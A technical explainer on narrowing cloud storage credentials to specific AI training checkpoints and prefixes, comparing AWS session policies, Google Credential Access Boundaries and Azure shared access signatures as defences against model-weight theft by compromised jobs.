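# Limiting storage credentials to particular checkpoints, prefixes and training runs

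## Checkpoints, object storage and the credentials that open them

Organisations that train large AI models save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they lose hours of work instead of weeks in a crash and can later test, fine-tune or release a particular version. Many checkpoints also hold optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume. Teams that train in the cloud usually keep all this in an object store, such as Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage or Azure Blob Storage, which holds files as named objects in buckets (called containers in Azure). A job, meaning one scheduled execution of code on a cluster, reads and writes those objects over the network. With each request, it presents a credential, a secret or token that the store uses to determine which permissions apply.

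In a hypothetical case, an engineer wants to score one checkpoint on a reasoning benchmark. Her single-machine job installs a benchmark package from a public repository. An attacker has tampered with the package, so hostile code runs inside the job and can use the job's storage credential. The job needs only one checkpoint, but the platform team set up a single role for all research jobs when the company had three models, and that role can read the whole bucket. The attacker lists the bucket and downloads the flagship model, its unreleased successor and every intermediate checkpoint of both.

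OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) explains that developing new models requires weights on research infrastructure, which makes the credentials for that infrastructure a target. Taking the weights offline would remove this problem but also stop the research. A team can instead limit what each credential permits.

### How a checkpoint sits in a bucket

Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take 140 GB. A common training set-up with the Adam optimizer keeps another 12 bytes per parameter (a full-precision copy of the weights and two running averages), which adds 840 GB. No single machine holds all of that during training. Each one holds a slice and writes its own slice to storage in parallel, and the resulting pieces are called shards. A small metadata file records which tensor sits in which shard. The checkpoint might look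 like this:

```
checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/manifest.json
checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/weights/shard-00000   (to 00015)
checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/optim/shard-00000     (to 00047)
```

That makes 65 objects and 980 GB. An evaluation needs only the manifest and the 16 weight shards. The store has no record that the 65 objects form one checkpoint. They share only the start of their names, so an access rule for that checkpoint has to identify them by that prefix.

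The slashes in object names are usually just part of the name, not folder separators. S3's general purpose buckets have a flat structure, according to *Organizing objects in the Amazon S3 console by using folders*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The console imitates folders by grouping objects whose names begin with the same string, called a prefix. A program can do the same by requesting the names under a given prefix and specifying a delimiter, usually the slash, at which to group them. In AWS's example, a bucket holds city data under names like `North America/USA/Washington/Seattle`, and a request with the prefix `North America/USA/` and a slash as the delimiter returns the list of states. With `checkpoints/` as the prefix, the same request returns the list of training runs.

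Because a prefix is only a string, a small mistake in a rule can grant access to the wrong runs. A rule that permits everything beginning with `checkpoints/run-04` covers run-041, but also run-040 and run-049. The trailing slash in `checkpoints/run-041/` keeps the rule from also matching run-0410. Renaming a "folder" in a flat bucket means copying every object to a new name, which the old rule may not cover. Some products have true directories, such as Azure storage with its hierarchical namespace enabled, and let a rule attach to the directory itself.

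Object names also affect speed. AWS limits each partitioned prefix to 3,500 write-type or 5,500 read-type requests per second, but doesn't limit the number of prefixes. A team that spreads the shards of one checkpoint over many prefixes to increase throughput may no longer be able to describe that checkpoint with a short access rule.

### Reading, listing, writing, overwriting, deleting

On S3, reading an object requires the `s3:GetObject` permission, which an administrator can restrict by object name. Listing objects requires a separate permission, `s3:ListBucket`, which applies to the whole bucket unless the administrator adds a condition on the prefix named in the request. A team can easily restrict reads but forget to restrict listing. The job then cannot fetch other runs' weights, but it can still see every run's name, step count and file sizes, which reveal a fair amount about the research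 programme. If the administrator removes the listing permission altogether, S3 returns "access denied" instead of "not found" when a requested object is missing, and resume code that probes for the latest checkpoint may mishandle that error.

The providers differ most in how they control writes. S3's `s3:PutObject` permission covers both creating and replacing objects, so a job that can save a checkpoint under a prefix can also overwrite older checkpoints there, unless the bucket's owner adds a rule that allows writes only to unused names. Google Cloud Storage requires both the create and delete permissions to replace an object. Azure's signed storage tokens have a "create" permission separate from "write". An attacker who can overwrite a checkpoint can plant altered weights or a malicious checkpoint file for the next job that loads it.

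Many training jobs delete their own old checkpoints to save money, so denying deletion to every job is impractical. Versioning reduces the risk because the store keeps earlier copies when a job overwrites or deletes an object. On S3, permanently deleting a particular old copy requires a separate permission, `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, which a training job rarely needs.

### How a job gets its credential

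An identity is anything to which the cloud provider can attach permissions, such as a person, a service account or a role. A role is an identity that people or programs take on temporarily. A policy is a document listing the actions an identity may perform on particular resources. AWS denies a request unless a policy allows it, and an explicit "deny" in any applicable policy overrides an "allow".

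Jobs used to get access through a permanent key pasted into a configuration file or an environment variable. Such keys work until somebody revokes them, and they tend to end up in logs and code repositories. Jobs now usually use short-lived tokens instead. An administrator can attach a role to a rented virtual machine, and software on the machine can then request a temporary credential for that role from a local metadata address. On Kubernetes, which many clusters use to schedule jobs, the job runs under a service account. The cluster gives the job a signed statement of that identity, which the cloud provider exchanges for a temporary credential. AWS role sessions last from 15 minutes to 12 hours, and the basic call defaults to one hour. The storage library fetches and renews the credential automatically, so the researcher may never learn which role the job is using.

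Short token lifetimes offer limited protection. Expiry stops a thief from using a copied token a week later, but it does little while hostile code is still running inside the job, because that code can request a new token just as the storage library does. Even in one hour, an attacker with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move 4.5 TB, enough for 32 copies of the 140 GB weights above.

### Reach, and three ways to shrink it

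It helps to have an exact word for what a credential permits. Call it reach: the set of all pairs (action, object) such that the store would let the holder of the credential perform that action on that object. In symbols, for a credential *c*,

R(*c*) = {(*a*, *o*) : the store permits *c* to perform action *a* on object *o*}.

If the invented company keeps 400 checkpoints like the one above, its bucket holds 26,000 objects, and the shared role's reach includes a read pair for each. The evaluation job needed 17 read pairs, plus permission to write a results file, so it had about 1,500 times the read access it needed. The count is a crude measure, since one pair that permits overwriting the production model matters more than a thousand that permit reading abandoned experiments. Reach also grows without any policy change, because a rule that covers the whole bucket also covers checkpoints added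 later.

Downscoping means deriving a new credential with a smaller reach from an existing credential or identity, so that R(new) is a proper subset of R(parent). A credential broker, a service that holds the broad parent credential, can do this when it issues credentials by giving each job a token that works only for the prefixes the job requested and the broker approved. The token limits the job's reach only if the job can't obtain the parent credential. If the machine's metadata address still provides credentials for the broad role, hostile code can ignore the narrow token and use those instead.

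An administrator can instead leave the job's identity unchanged and attach grants to the data, specifying which identities can read a given bucket or prefix. This makes it easy to check who can read the flagship model. But these grants can't distinguish between jobs that share an identity, so if all research jobs run as one role, giving the evaluation job access gives it to all of them.

The remaining option is to give every training run its own identity, or at least a label that policies can test. Logs then record which run read what, and revoking one run's access leaves the others working. However, somebody has to keep creating identities, stay within provider limits and remove old ones. The methods work well together, and in practice a grant on a prefix is often of little use until the runs have separate identities.

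Narrower credentials don't stop a job from leaking what it legitimately reads. The compromised evaluation in the example would still have access to the 140 GB it was meant to evaluate, and no storage policy can distinguish a download for scoring from a download for theft. Narrowing limits the loss to one checkpoint instead of 400, which helps little if that checkpoint is the flagship model.

Protecting the last checkpoint takes controls on what leaves the network. In its May 2025 report on activating its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, Anthropic described preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold weights. Because weights are large, a low enough rate limit gives defenders time to notice a theft in progress. At 10 megabits per second, the 140 GB in the example would take about 31 hours to leave. Anthropic expected to reach limits that low only "over time".

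### What RAND and the AI companies have published

The standard reference on stealing model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 distinct attack vectors and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The report recommends gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems and reducing the number of people authorised to access them. *Picking AI's brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes two weight-theft vectors that bear directly on storage credentials: a misconfigured policy that gives unintended access, and extra copies of weights that nobody monitors.

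Centralising checkpoints is good advice against stray copies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) still treats it as feasible, distinguishing weights, which can be centralised on secured servers, from research ideas, which leak through conversation. But once every checkpoint is in one well-guarded place, it matters more how much each credential for that place gives access to.

The companies' own commitments mostly concern access by people. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended that no person have persistent access to production-critical environments and that staff ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a reason. By May 2025 Anthropic had automated this for weights. An employee who needs them authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's approval, and the permission later expires. The same report lists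 role-based access with least privilege (giving each role only the access its work requires) and restricted storage locations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 but does not promise that Anthropic will do so alone.

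OpenAI's published controls are similar. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights, and limits interface access to model parameters to authorised personnel. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* covers workloads in more detail. It was published in August 2026, after a security incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI reported stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and fewer standing privileges in its research environment. It also designed its network controls so that one compromised workload cannot, by itself, get unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. That standard is close to the right one for the evaluation job, but OpenAI applied it to networks and gave no equivalent for checkpoints.

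Anthropic's 2025 report and both of these OpenAI documents leave out how much of the checkpoint store a single job's credential can read. The approval rules don't fill this gap, because an engineer needs a colleague's consent to access the weights herself, while a job she has already launched may be reading the same objects with a token that renews itself. The omission doesn't necessarily mean that these companies run everything under one shared role, since Anthropic notes that its published table leaves out some controls, and firms have good reason not to publish their access policies.

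The most specific public description of storage access is in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). It describes an internal service, AccessManager, that requires several approvers before it grants access to a storage account containing sensitive weights. Grants for sensitive resources expire. OpenAI also allowed only authorised workloads and users to retrieve stored secrets. But each approval applied to a whole storage account. An Azure storage account can hold many containers, each with any number of checkpoints, so one approval might have covered a single run's output or several years of models.

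## How AWS session policies narrow a role

On AWS, the evaluation job from the opening example can keep using the shared research role without access to all 400 checkpoints. When a program requests a temporary credential for a role, it can attach a session policy, a short document that limits what that one credential may do. The role doesn't change, so other jobs aren't affected.

AWS's documentation is the best authority on how AWS decides whether to allow a request, but it isn't evidence of how often teams write session policies correctly or whether one has ever stopped a theft.

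### From request to credential

The call is named AssumeRole, and it goes to the AWS Security Token Service (STS), which issues temporary credentials. Suppose the company runs a credential broker under a role of its own. To prepare the evaluation job, the broker would run a command like this:

```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/research-jobs \
  --role-session-name eval-7731 \
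  --policy file://eval-7731.json \
  --duration-seconds 3600
```

The string beginning with `arn` is an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), the full identifier that AWS gives to a role, bucket or key. The caller chooses the session name, which later appears in the access logs.

STS first checks the role's trust policy, which lists who may assume the role. If the trust policy names the broker's role and both roles belong to the same AWS account, the broker needs no further permission. AWS's *Announcing an update to IAM role trust policy behavior* explains that a permission on the caller's side is not enough by itself, because AWS treats roles and encryption keys as sensitive resources whose own policies must grant access. A trust policy can also name the whole account and leave the choice of callers to the account's other policies, but AWS warns that this may let in more callers than the owner intended.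 Because the session policy is optional, any job that can assume `research-jobs` directly can omit it and get the full role.

The broker can supply the session policy as text, called an inline policy, or refer to managed policies, which are stored in the account under their own ARNs. Managed policies suit restrictions that many jobs share, such as "read only", while an inline policy suits a checkpoint path that differs from job to job.

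If the checks succeed, STS returns an access key ID, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. The broker passes these to the job, whose storage library signs each request with the keys and includes the token. According to AWS's *How do I resolve the "PackedPolicyTooLarge" error*, STS stores the session policy's data in the session token. The restriction therefore still applies if someone copies the credential.

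AWS ignores the broker's own permissions when it evaluates a request signed with the new keys. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes the caller as temporarily giving up its original permissions, but this applies only to those requests. The broker keeps its old credential and can use it at any time.

### What the session can do

The session's permissions are the intersection of the role's policy and the session policy, so a request succeeds only if both allow it. Suppose the role can read and write everything under `checkpoints/`, and the broker passes a session policy that allows reading and deleting under `checkpoints/run-041/`:

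| Request | Role's policy allows it | Session policy allows it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a shard of run-041 | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Read a shard of run-052 | Yes | No | Fails |
| Write a shard to run-041 | Yes | No | Fails |
| Delete a shard of run-041 | No | Yes | Fails |

The session can only read run-041. The failed deletion shows that a mistake in a broker's session policy can give a job more of the role's permissions than it needs, but never permissions the role lacks.

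A bucket can also have its own policy, which grants access by naming who may do what, and the session policy doesn't always limit that access. If the bucket policy names the role, AWS adds the grant to the role's own permissions, and the session policy still caps the total. If the bucket policy names one particular session of the role, AWS adds the grant after creating the session, and the session policy doesn't limit it.

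Let *I* be what the role's own policy allows, *S* what the session policy allows, *B*ʳ what the bucket policy grants to the role and *B*ˢ what it grants to the session by name. Let *D* be everything that any policy explicitly denies. When the role and the bucket belong to the same account, the session's reach is

R(session) = (((*I* ∪ *B*ʳ) ∩ *S*) ∪ *B*ˢ) \ *D*

The formula leaves out the further caps that an organisation can set on whole accounts. If the bucket belongs to a different account, AWS requires both an identity-based policy and the bucket policy to allow the request.

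The exception sounds obscure, but it is easy to trigger by accident. Suppose an engineer once debugged a failing evaluation by adding this name to the bucket policy, with permission to read everything:

```
arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/research-jobs/eval
```

From then on, every session of that role named `eval` can read the whole bucket, however narrow its session policy, and the caller chooses the session name. A team that relies on session policies should search its bucket policies for `assumed-role/` and remove such grants, or at least make the broker generate the session names.

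An explicit deny overrides any allow, whatever its source, so it gives some protection against grants the team has missed. The broker can include one in the session policy to block reads and writes of any object outside the approved paths. This makes the policy longer, and session policies have a tight size limit.

### A policy for one checkpoint

If the bucket's name is `example-models`, this session policy lets the evaluation job read its checkpoint and write its results:

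```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/manifest.json",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/weights/*"
      ],
      "Action": "s3:GetObject"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models",
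      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
          "s3:prefix": "checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/*"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/results/eval-7731/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:GenerateDataKey"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:us-east-1:111122223333:key/KEY-ID"
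    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement reduces the job's read access from 26,000 objects to the 17 it needs. The job cannot read the optimizer shards because their names begin with `optim/` instead of `weights/`.

Reading and listing need different kinds of resource. `s3:GetObject` acts on an object, so its resource is an object's path, in which an asterisk can stand for any ending. `s3:ListBucket` acts on the bucket, so its resource is the bucket's ARN with no path after it. If a policy gives `example-models/checkpoints/run-041/*` as the resource for listing, the statement matches nothing and the job's list calls fail. The obvious fix is to allow listing on the whole bucket, but that exposes the name of every run.

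The condition on `s3:prefix` avoids that by comparing the prefix sent in each list request with the permitted pattern. A request for `checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/` succeeds, but a request fails if it asks for `checkpoints/`, leaves off the final slash or has no prefix. A loader that checks the parent folder before opening a file will also stop with an error. Teams should expect a few of these failures when they first narrow a job's access.

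The last statement concerns encryption. S3 encrypts new objects with its own keys by default, and jobs need no extra permission for those. Many organisations instead keep their own keys in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). A job then needs `kms:Decrypt` on the key to read an object and `kms:GenerateDataKey` to write one. AWS also lists key policies, along with trust policies, as exceptions that must explicitly allow access. The session policy must include the key permissions even if the role already has them, because the session gets only the permissions that both allow. If the session policy lists only S3 actions, the job will get "access denied" on objects encrypted with the KMS key, even when their paths are correct.

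Limiting which encryption keys a session can use does little to narrow its access if all checkpoints share one key. Encrypting the flagship model's weights with a separate key would add a second barrier. If a session policy included the flagship's path by mistake but allowed only the ordinary key, the session still couldn't decrypt the weights.

A broker would normally build such a policy from a template, inserting the run and step that the job requested. It has to check those values first, because an asterisk is a wildcard in a resource path and a request for the run `*` would produce a policy that covers every run.

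### How much fits

A caller can pass one inline session policy and up to ten managed ones. According to AWS, the inline policy and the ARNs of any managed policies can't exceed 2,048 characters in total. AWS doesn't raise these limits on request.

With white space removed and a real key identifier filled in, the policy above takes about 660 characters, so one checkpoint fits easily. A policy for a job that compares many checkpoints soon runs out of space, because each extra path of the form `arn:aws:s3:::example-models/checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/*` takes 63 characters with its punctuation. A policy that allows only reads, with no listing or encryption statements, has room for about 30 such paths.

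A second limit, on the size of the session token, is harder to plan for. STS compresses the session policy, the managed policies' ARNs and any session tags (labels that the caller attaches to the session) into this token, and AWS concedes that callers may not easily be able to predict how much of the space a request will use. A request can therefore meet the 2,048-character limit and still fail with the error `PackedPolicyTooLarge`. A forum question, *PackedPolicSize limit varies from one AWS account to the other*, reports the error at 1,024 characters with a related STS call.

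A successful response includes the percentage of the space used, so a broker can raise an alarm before requests start to fail. AWS now reports that figure in `SessionTokenUtilization` and has deprecated the older `PackedPolicySize` field. AWS's reference page for the call, *AssumeRole*, still lists only the old field, so an alarm based on that page alone would use the deprecated field.

AWS suggests saving space by removing optional statement labels, using managed policies instead of inline text, and shortening resource names with wildcards where appropriate. However, a wildcard pattern such as `run-04*` can give a job access to runs it doesn't need. For jobs that need many paths, it is better to keep a longer policy on the role and have it check a session tag, so that the request carries only the tag.

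### Expiry and early cut-off

The administrator sets a maximum session length for each role, between one and 12 hours. If the caller is already using a role's temporary credentials, which AWS calls role chaining, the new session can last at most one hour. A request for a longer session fails, and AWS says customers can't raise this limit.

This cap will apply to most brokers, since a service running in the cloud normally gets its own access through a role. A 30-day training run would need at least 720 successive credentials. If the broker is down when one expires, the next checkpoint save fails. The job also needs code that fetches replacements, because keys copied into an environment variable at launch stop working after an hour.

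AWS also limits each account to 600 STS requests per second in each region by default, and several kinds of call share that quota. If 10,000 training processes each requested a credential at the same moment, they would use about 17 seconds' worth of the quota, so it makes sense to issue one credential per machine or per run.

A cluster can avoid role chaining by using AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity, which accepts the cluster's signed statement of a job's identity instead of AWS credentials. Sessions can then last up to the role's maximum. But a job that holds the signed statement can make the call itself and leave out the session policy, so something other than the job has to attach the policy. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service can do this for a pod (the group of containers in which a job runs).

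The one-hour cap does have a security benefit if only the broker can renew a job's credential. The broker can stop renewing a compromised job's credential, which ends the attacker's access within the hour.

An hour may still be too long. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke a credential after STS has issued it. But AWS checks the credential's permissions at every request, so an administrator can get the same result by denying it all actions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a console button that attaches a policy to the role, denying all actions to every session issued before the click or within roughly 30 seconds after it. At the invented company, this would interrupt every research job to stop one. Sessions created later work normally, including the attacker's, so the administrator must also prevent the compromised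 job from getting a new credential.

AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes more selective methods. An administrator can deny a single session by its name, which works well if the broker gives each job a unique one. The name can change if the session assumes another role, but a source identity, which the caller can set during AssumeRole, stays fixed and carries over into later sessions. If a bucket policy also grants access, the administrator needs to add an explicit deny rather than just delete the role's permissions.

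AWS says policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect. At 10 gigabits per second, an attacker can download the 140 GB of weights in less than two minutes. Cutting off access early can protect the checkpoints that the attacker hasn't reached yet, but probably not the first one.

### When a job narrows its own credential

Each job can call AssumeRole itself, which avoids having to build and run a separate broker service. Smolen's *Using IAM Roles with Session Policies for Least Privilege* describes how the education software company Clever did this in services that handled thousands of customers' data. Each customer's files were under a separate prefix in a shared bucket, and the service's role could read the entire bucket. When a request came in, the code took the customer's number from the authenticated login and assumed its own role again with a session policy for that customer's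 prefix. It then gave the restricted credentials to its S3 client. If a mistake elsewhere in the code produced a path with another customer's number, S3 denied access.

Clever's session policy allowed every S3 action (`s3:*`) under the prefix, while the role allowed only `s3:GetObject`. A session had only the permissions that both allowed, so it could only read one customer's files. This depends on the role staying read-only. If an administrator later allowed the role to delete objects, every narrowed session could delete objects under its prefix too.

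Smolen compares the method to unit tests and calls it a "double check" against coding errors. In training code, a clean-up script with the wrong run number can delete another team's checkpoints, and a resume routine can load the newest checkpoint from the wrong directory. With a self-narrowed credential, both attempts fail with an error message.

The method also stops an attacker who controls a job's input but not its code. Suppose an evaluation service lets users submit the path of the checkpoint they want to test, and an attacker submits the flagship model's path. If the service has already narrowed its credential based on the user's login, S3 refuses the read.

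The tampered benchmark package is a harder case because it runs as part of the job. It can still get the role's ordinary credential from the machine's metadata address, or call AssumeRole again without a session policy. A compromised job's reach is the union of the reaches of all the credentials it can obtain. Since the narrowed credential's reach is a subset of the parent's,

R(narrowed) ∪ R(parent) = R(parent)

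and the narrowing has no effect on what the attacker can take. Smolen likens the technique to dropping privileges. On a Unix system, a process can permanently give up administrator rights before it handles untrusted input. AssumeRole has no equivalent step, because it issues a second credential and leaves the first one working.

In Clever's recipe, a role needs only a permission in its own policy to assume itself. According to AWS's *Update a role trust policy*, the role's trust policy must now also name the role or its account. When AWS announced the change, it said that about 0.0001% of roles were affected, and that in almost all cases the code was needlessly requesting a credential it already had. AWS accepted narrowing as a legitimate reason for a role to assume itself, but recommended using a second role that can't assume the first. It also suggested a trust condition that only the machine's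 original credential can meet.

Both suggestions prevent anyone from exchanging a narrowed credential for a broader one, which helps if a thief finds only the narrowed keys, for instance in a log file. Clever's session policy should also prevent this, because it allows no STS actions. With any of these measures, however, the job still has the original credential, and code inside the job could use it to assume the second role without the session policy.

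To contain the tampered package, something outside the job has to make the call that assumes the role. AWS's *Create fine-grained session permissions using IAM managed policies* describes a broker that does this for employees. The broker checks who they are and passes the session policy when it assumes the role for them. For the evaluation job, the team would also have to block the machine's metadata address and ensure that the trust policy admits the broker but not the job. The package could then read only 17 objects and write to only one results folder.

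The broker can still assume the full role, so an attacker who takes over the broker gets all of the role's permissions. But the broker is a single small program that never needs to install a benchmark from a public repository. A team without a central broker can use a launcher that requests the narrowed credential and then starts the job, as long as the job's code can't read the launcher's memory or use its identity. Running both as processes under the same user account on one machine doesn't meet that condition.

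## How Google and Azure issue narrowed storage tokens

A company that keeps its checkpoints on Google Cloud or Azure can build the same kind of broker as on AWS, but it narrows tokens differently. On Google Cloud, the broker exchanges a broad token for a narrower one. On Azure, the broker makes the token itself by signing a short statement of what the holder may do, usually without contacting Azure each time.

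### Google's Credential Access Boundary

Google calls its list of restrictions a Credential Access Boundary. According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, a boundary contains up to ten rules. Each rule identifies a bucket, caps the permissions available there and can add a condition on object names. This boundary limits a token to one checkpoint:

```
{
  "accessBoundary": {
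    "accessBoundaryRules": [
      {
        "availableResource": "//storage.googleapis.com/projects/_/buckets/example-models",
        "availablePermissions": ["inRole:roles/storage.objectViewer"],
        "availabilityCondition": {
          "title": "run-041 step-12000 only",
          "expression": "resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/example-models/objects/checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/') || api.getAttribute('storage.googleapis.com/objectListPrefix', '').startsWith('checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/')"
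        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `availableResource` field always specifies a whole bucket. The `availablePermissions` field takes roles instead of individual permissions, so `inRole:roles/storage.objectViewer` limits the token to at most the permissions in the Storage Object Viewer role, mainly reading and listing. If no predefined role fits, the team can write a custom one. The title is only a label for people.

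The expression that narrows the token has two tests joined by `||`, meaning "or". The first compares the object's full name with the permitted prefix, which is enough for reads. It fails for list requests because they act on the bucket, so `resource.name` is only `projects/_/buckets/example-models`. The second test checks the prefix sent with the list request. If the request has no prefix, Google substitutes the empty string `''` and the test fails, so the job can't list the other runs.

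The sample brokers in Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* use only the first test. A team that copies them will get tokens that can read a shard but can't list a folder, so resume code that searches for the latest step will fail.

Some of the samples are also risky to copy. When requesting a token, the Python and Node.js samples use the first three characters of the object's name as the prefix. Google notes in the comments that this is for illustration, but if every object's name starts with `checkpoints/`, the prefix is `che` and the token grants access to every checkpoint in the bucket. The samples also insert the requested prefix directly into the expression. A real broker should refuse an empty prefix, which would match the whole bucket, and any prefix containing a quotation mark, which could end the string early and let the requester add their own condition.

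The boundary above covers all 65 objects in the checkpoint. To leave out the optimizer shards, the team can replace the first test with two, one for `manifest.json` and one for `weights/`. A second rule with the Storage Object Creator role would let the job write under `results/eval-7731/`. That role lacks the delete permission needed to replace an object, so the job could add results but not overwrite earlier ones. The same role would protect a training run's old checkpoints, if the run doesn't need to delete any of them.

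A boundary can remove permissions but never add them. If *C* is the set of action and object pairs that the boundary allows, then

R(new) = R(parent) ∩ *C*

On AWS, a bucket policy that names a session can bypass the session policy. Google Cloud describes no such exception and says a token has no permissions outside its boundary.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

The broker starts with an ordinary OAuth 2.0 access token for a service account that can read the bucket. OAuth 2.0 is a common standard for letting software act on an account's behalf. The broker sends this token and the boundary to Google's Security Token Service, which returns a new token and usually the number of seconds until it expires. In Google's example, the new token lasts one hour. If the original token belongs to a person, the new one expires when the original does. The new token is a bearer token, so anyone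 with a copy can use it.

The documentation for Google's Python authentication library suggests running the broker on a server in a private network, where jobs send it authenticated requests. Each job can give its storage library a refresh handler, a function that requests another token from the broker when the current one expires. A 30-day training run can then keep saving checkpoints without holding the broad token. The company running the broker has to write the code that decides which prefix each job may access.

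Google's samples, again for illustration, generate the narrowed token inside the program that uses it instead of sending it over the network. Like self-narrowing on AWS, this wouldn't restrict a tampered benchmark package.

With the older method, the broker calls Google every time it needs a token with a different boundary. Google now recommends a local method, in which the broker fetches cryptographic material from the Security Token Service and uses it for a set period, such as an hour, to generate tokens with any boundaries. If 10,000 jobs each needed their own prefix, a single broker using the local method would make about one call an hour instead of 10,000.

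Among Google's client libraries, only the Java one can do this. The Go, Node.js and Python libraries still make a call for each token. Training code, most of which is in Python, can still use the tokens, because only the broker that makes them has to be in Java. The company should guard the cryptographic material as closely as the parent credential, since a thief could use it to make tokens for any prefix the service account can read.

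Boundaries work only for Cloud Storage and only with OAuth access tokens. If the evaluation job also needs a database, it needs a second credential, and Google Cloud advises creating several service accounts with different roles in such cases. The team must make sure that the second account can't read the checkpoint bucket, or the hostile package can use that account to read it.

The limit of ten rules still allows a token to cover more than ten prefixes, because one condition can join several. Each token can have only one boundary, so nobody can narrow a token that has already been narrowed.

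Tokens issued by following Google Cloud's instructions have an expiry time, but the instructions don't include a way to cancel a single token early. To stop a compromised job, an administrator could remove the service account's role on the bucket. This should work because a narrowed token can only use permissions that the account still has, but it would also stop every other job whose token came from that account. A team could limit the disruption by using a separate service account for its most valuable models.

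### Azure's shared access signatures

Azure's equivalent is the shared access signature (SAS), a set of parameters that a program adds to an object's address. For the evaluation job, the main ones would be:

```
sr=d                       a directory or prefix
sdd=3                      three levels down: checkpoints/run-041/step-12000
sp=rl                      read and list
se=2026-12-05T18:00:00Z    stops working at 18:00 UTC
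spr=https                  encrypted connections only
sig=...                    the signature
```

The last parameter is an HMAC, a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Azure recomputes the code when a request arrives and refuses the request if the two codes differ. A thief who changes `step-12000` to another step would need the key to produce a matching code. The team should set `spr` explicitly, because the default also allows unencrypted connections.

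Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* lists three types of shared access signature (SAS). An account SAS can cover several storage services in one storage account and allow operations on the services themselves. A service SAS covers a resource in one service, such as a container or a single object (a blob) in Blob Storage. The issuer signs both types with the account key, a secret that gives control of everything in the storage account. Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally published an account SAS in 2020, and the leak came to light only in 2023.

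An attacker who compromises a broker that signs with the account key gains much more access than the broker needs. Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage blobs* acknowledged that the key gives a token-issuing service full control of the account, when the service may only need to read specific content.

The third type, the user delegation SAS, is signed without the account key. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the broker logs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and requests a user delegation key that lasts up to seven days. It can then sign any number of tokens with that key without calling Azure again. A token permits only what both its signature and the broker's own roles allow. The role for requesting the key must cover at least the whole storage account, but the broker's permission to read data can be limited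 to one container. Azure then refuses requests made with a token the broker signs for a different container.

Azure has separate "create" and "write" permissions, so a training run with "create" but not "write" can save new checkpoints but can't replace old ones. But each signature has one scope and one set of permissions, so the evaluation job needs one signature to read the checkpoint and another to write its results. Excluding the optimizer shards takes three signatures, because the manifest and the `weights/` directory are separate resources. The job's code then has to pick the right signature for each path, which a storage library that expects a single credential may not do by itself.

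Azure also lets the issuer restrict a signature to a range of internet addresses, which could help protect against copied tokens, but this doesn't work for a typical training cluster. When the job and the storage account are in the same Azure region, requests travel over private addresses, and Azure rejects them if the signature specifies a public one. Microsoft recommends virtual network rules for that case.

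### Revoking a signature

An administrator can cancel a signature made with the account key by replacing the key, but this also invalidates every other signature made with the old key. A service SAS avoids this if it refers to a stored access policy, a record that the administrator can later edit or delete to change or revoke access. The other two types of SAS don't support stored access policies.

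An administrator can revoke a user delegation SAS by revoking the storage account's delegation keys or removing the signer's role. If one broker signs for every job, either method interrupts every job. As on AWS, the broker can avoid this by issuing tokens that last an hour and not renewing a compromised job's token. The broker can also put a correlation identifier in each SAS, which links storage log entries to the broker's own records and helps the team identify which job's token an attacker used.

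### What changed on Azure in 2026

The most useful change for checkpoints came in April, when Microsoft made it possible for a user delegation SAS to cover a prefix in ordinary Blob Storage accounts as well as those with true directories (despindola, 2026, *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*). Before then, a signature in an account without true directories could cover only a whole container or a single blob. The evaluation job would have needed 17 signatures to read 17 objects, or one signature for everything in the container. Because the `sdd` parameter counts whole directory levels, a signature for `run-041` shouldn't also match `run-0410`.

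The announcement lists support in the REST interface and in a beta of the .NET library. Its .NET sample is a poor template because it signs with a shared account key and allows every permission. Microsoft's reference page still lists directory scope as available only for accounts with a hierarchical namespace. Provider documentation is good evidence of how a token is meant to work, but it can be out of date about what an account supports, so a team should test a new signature by trying to read a neighbouring run with it.

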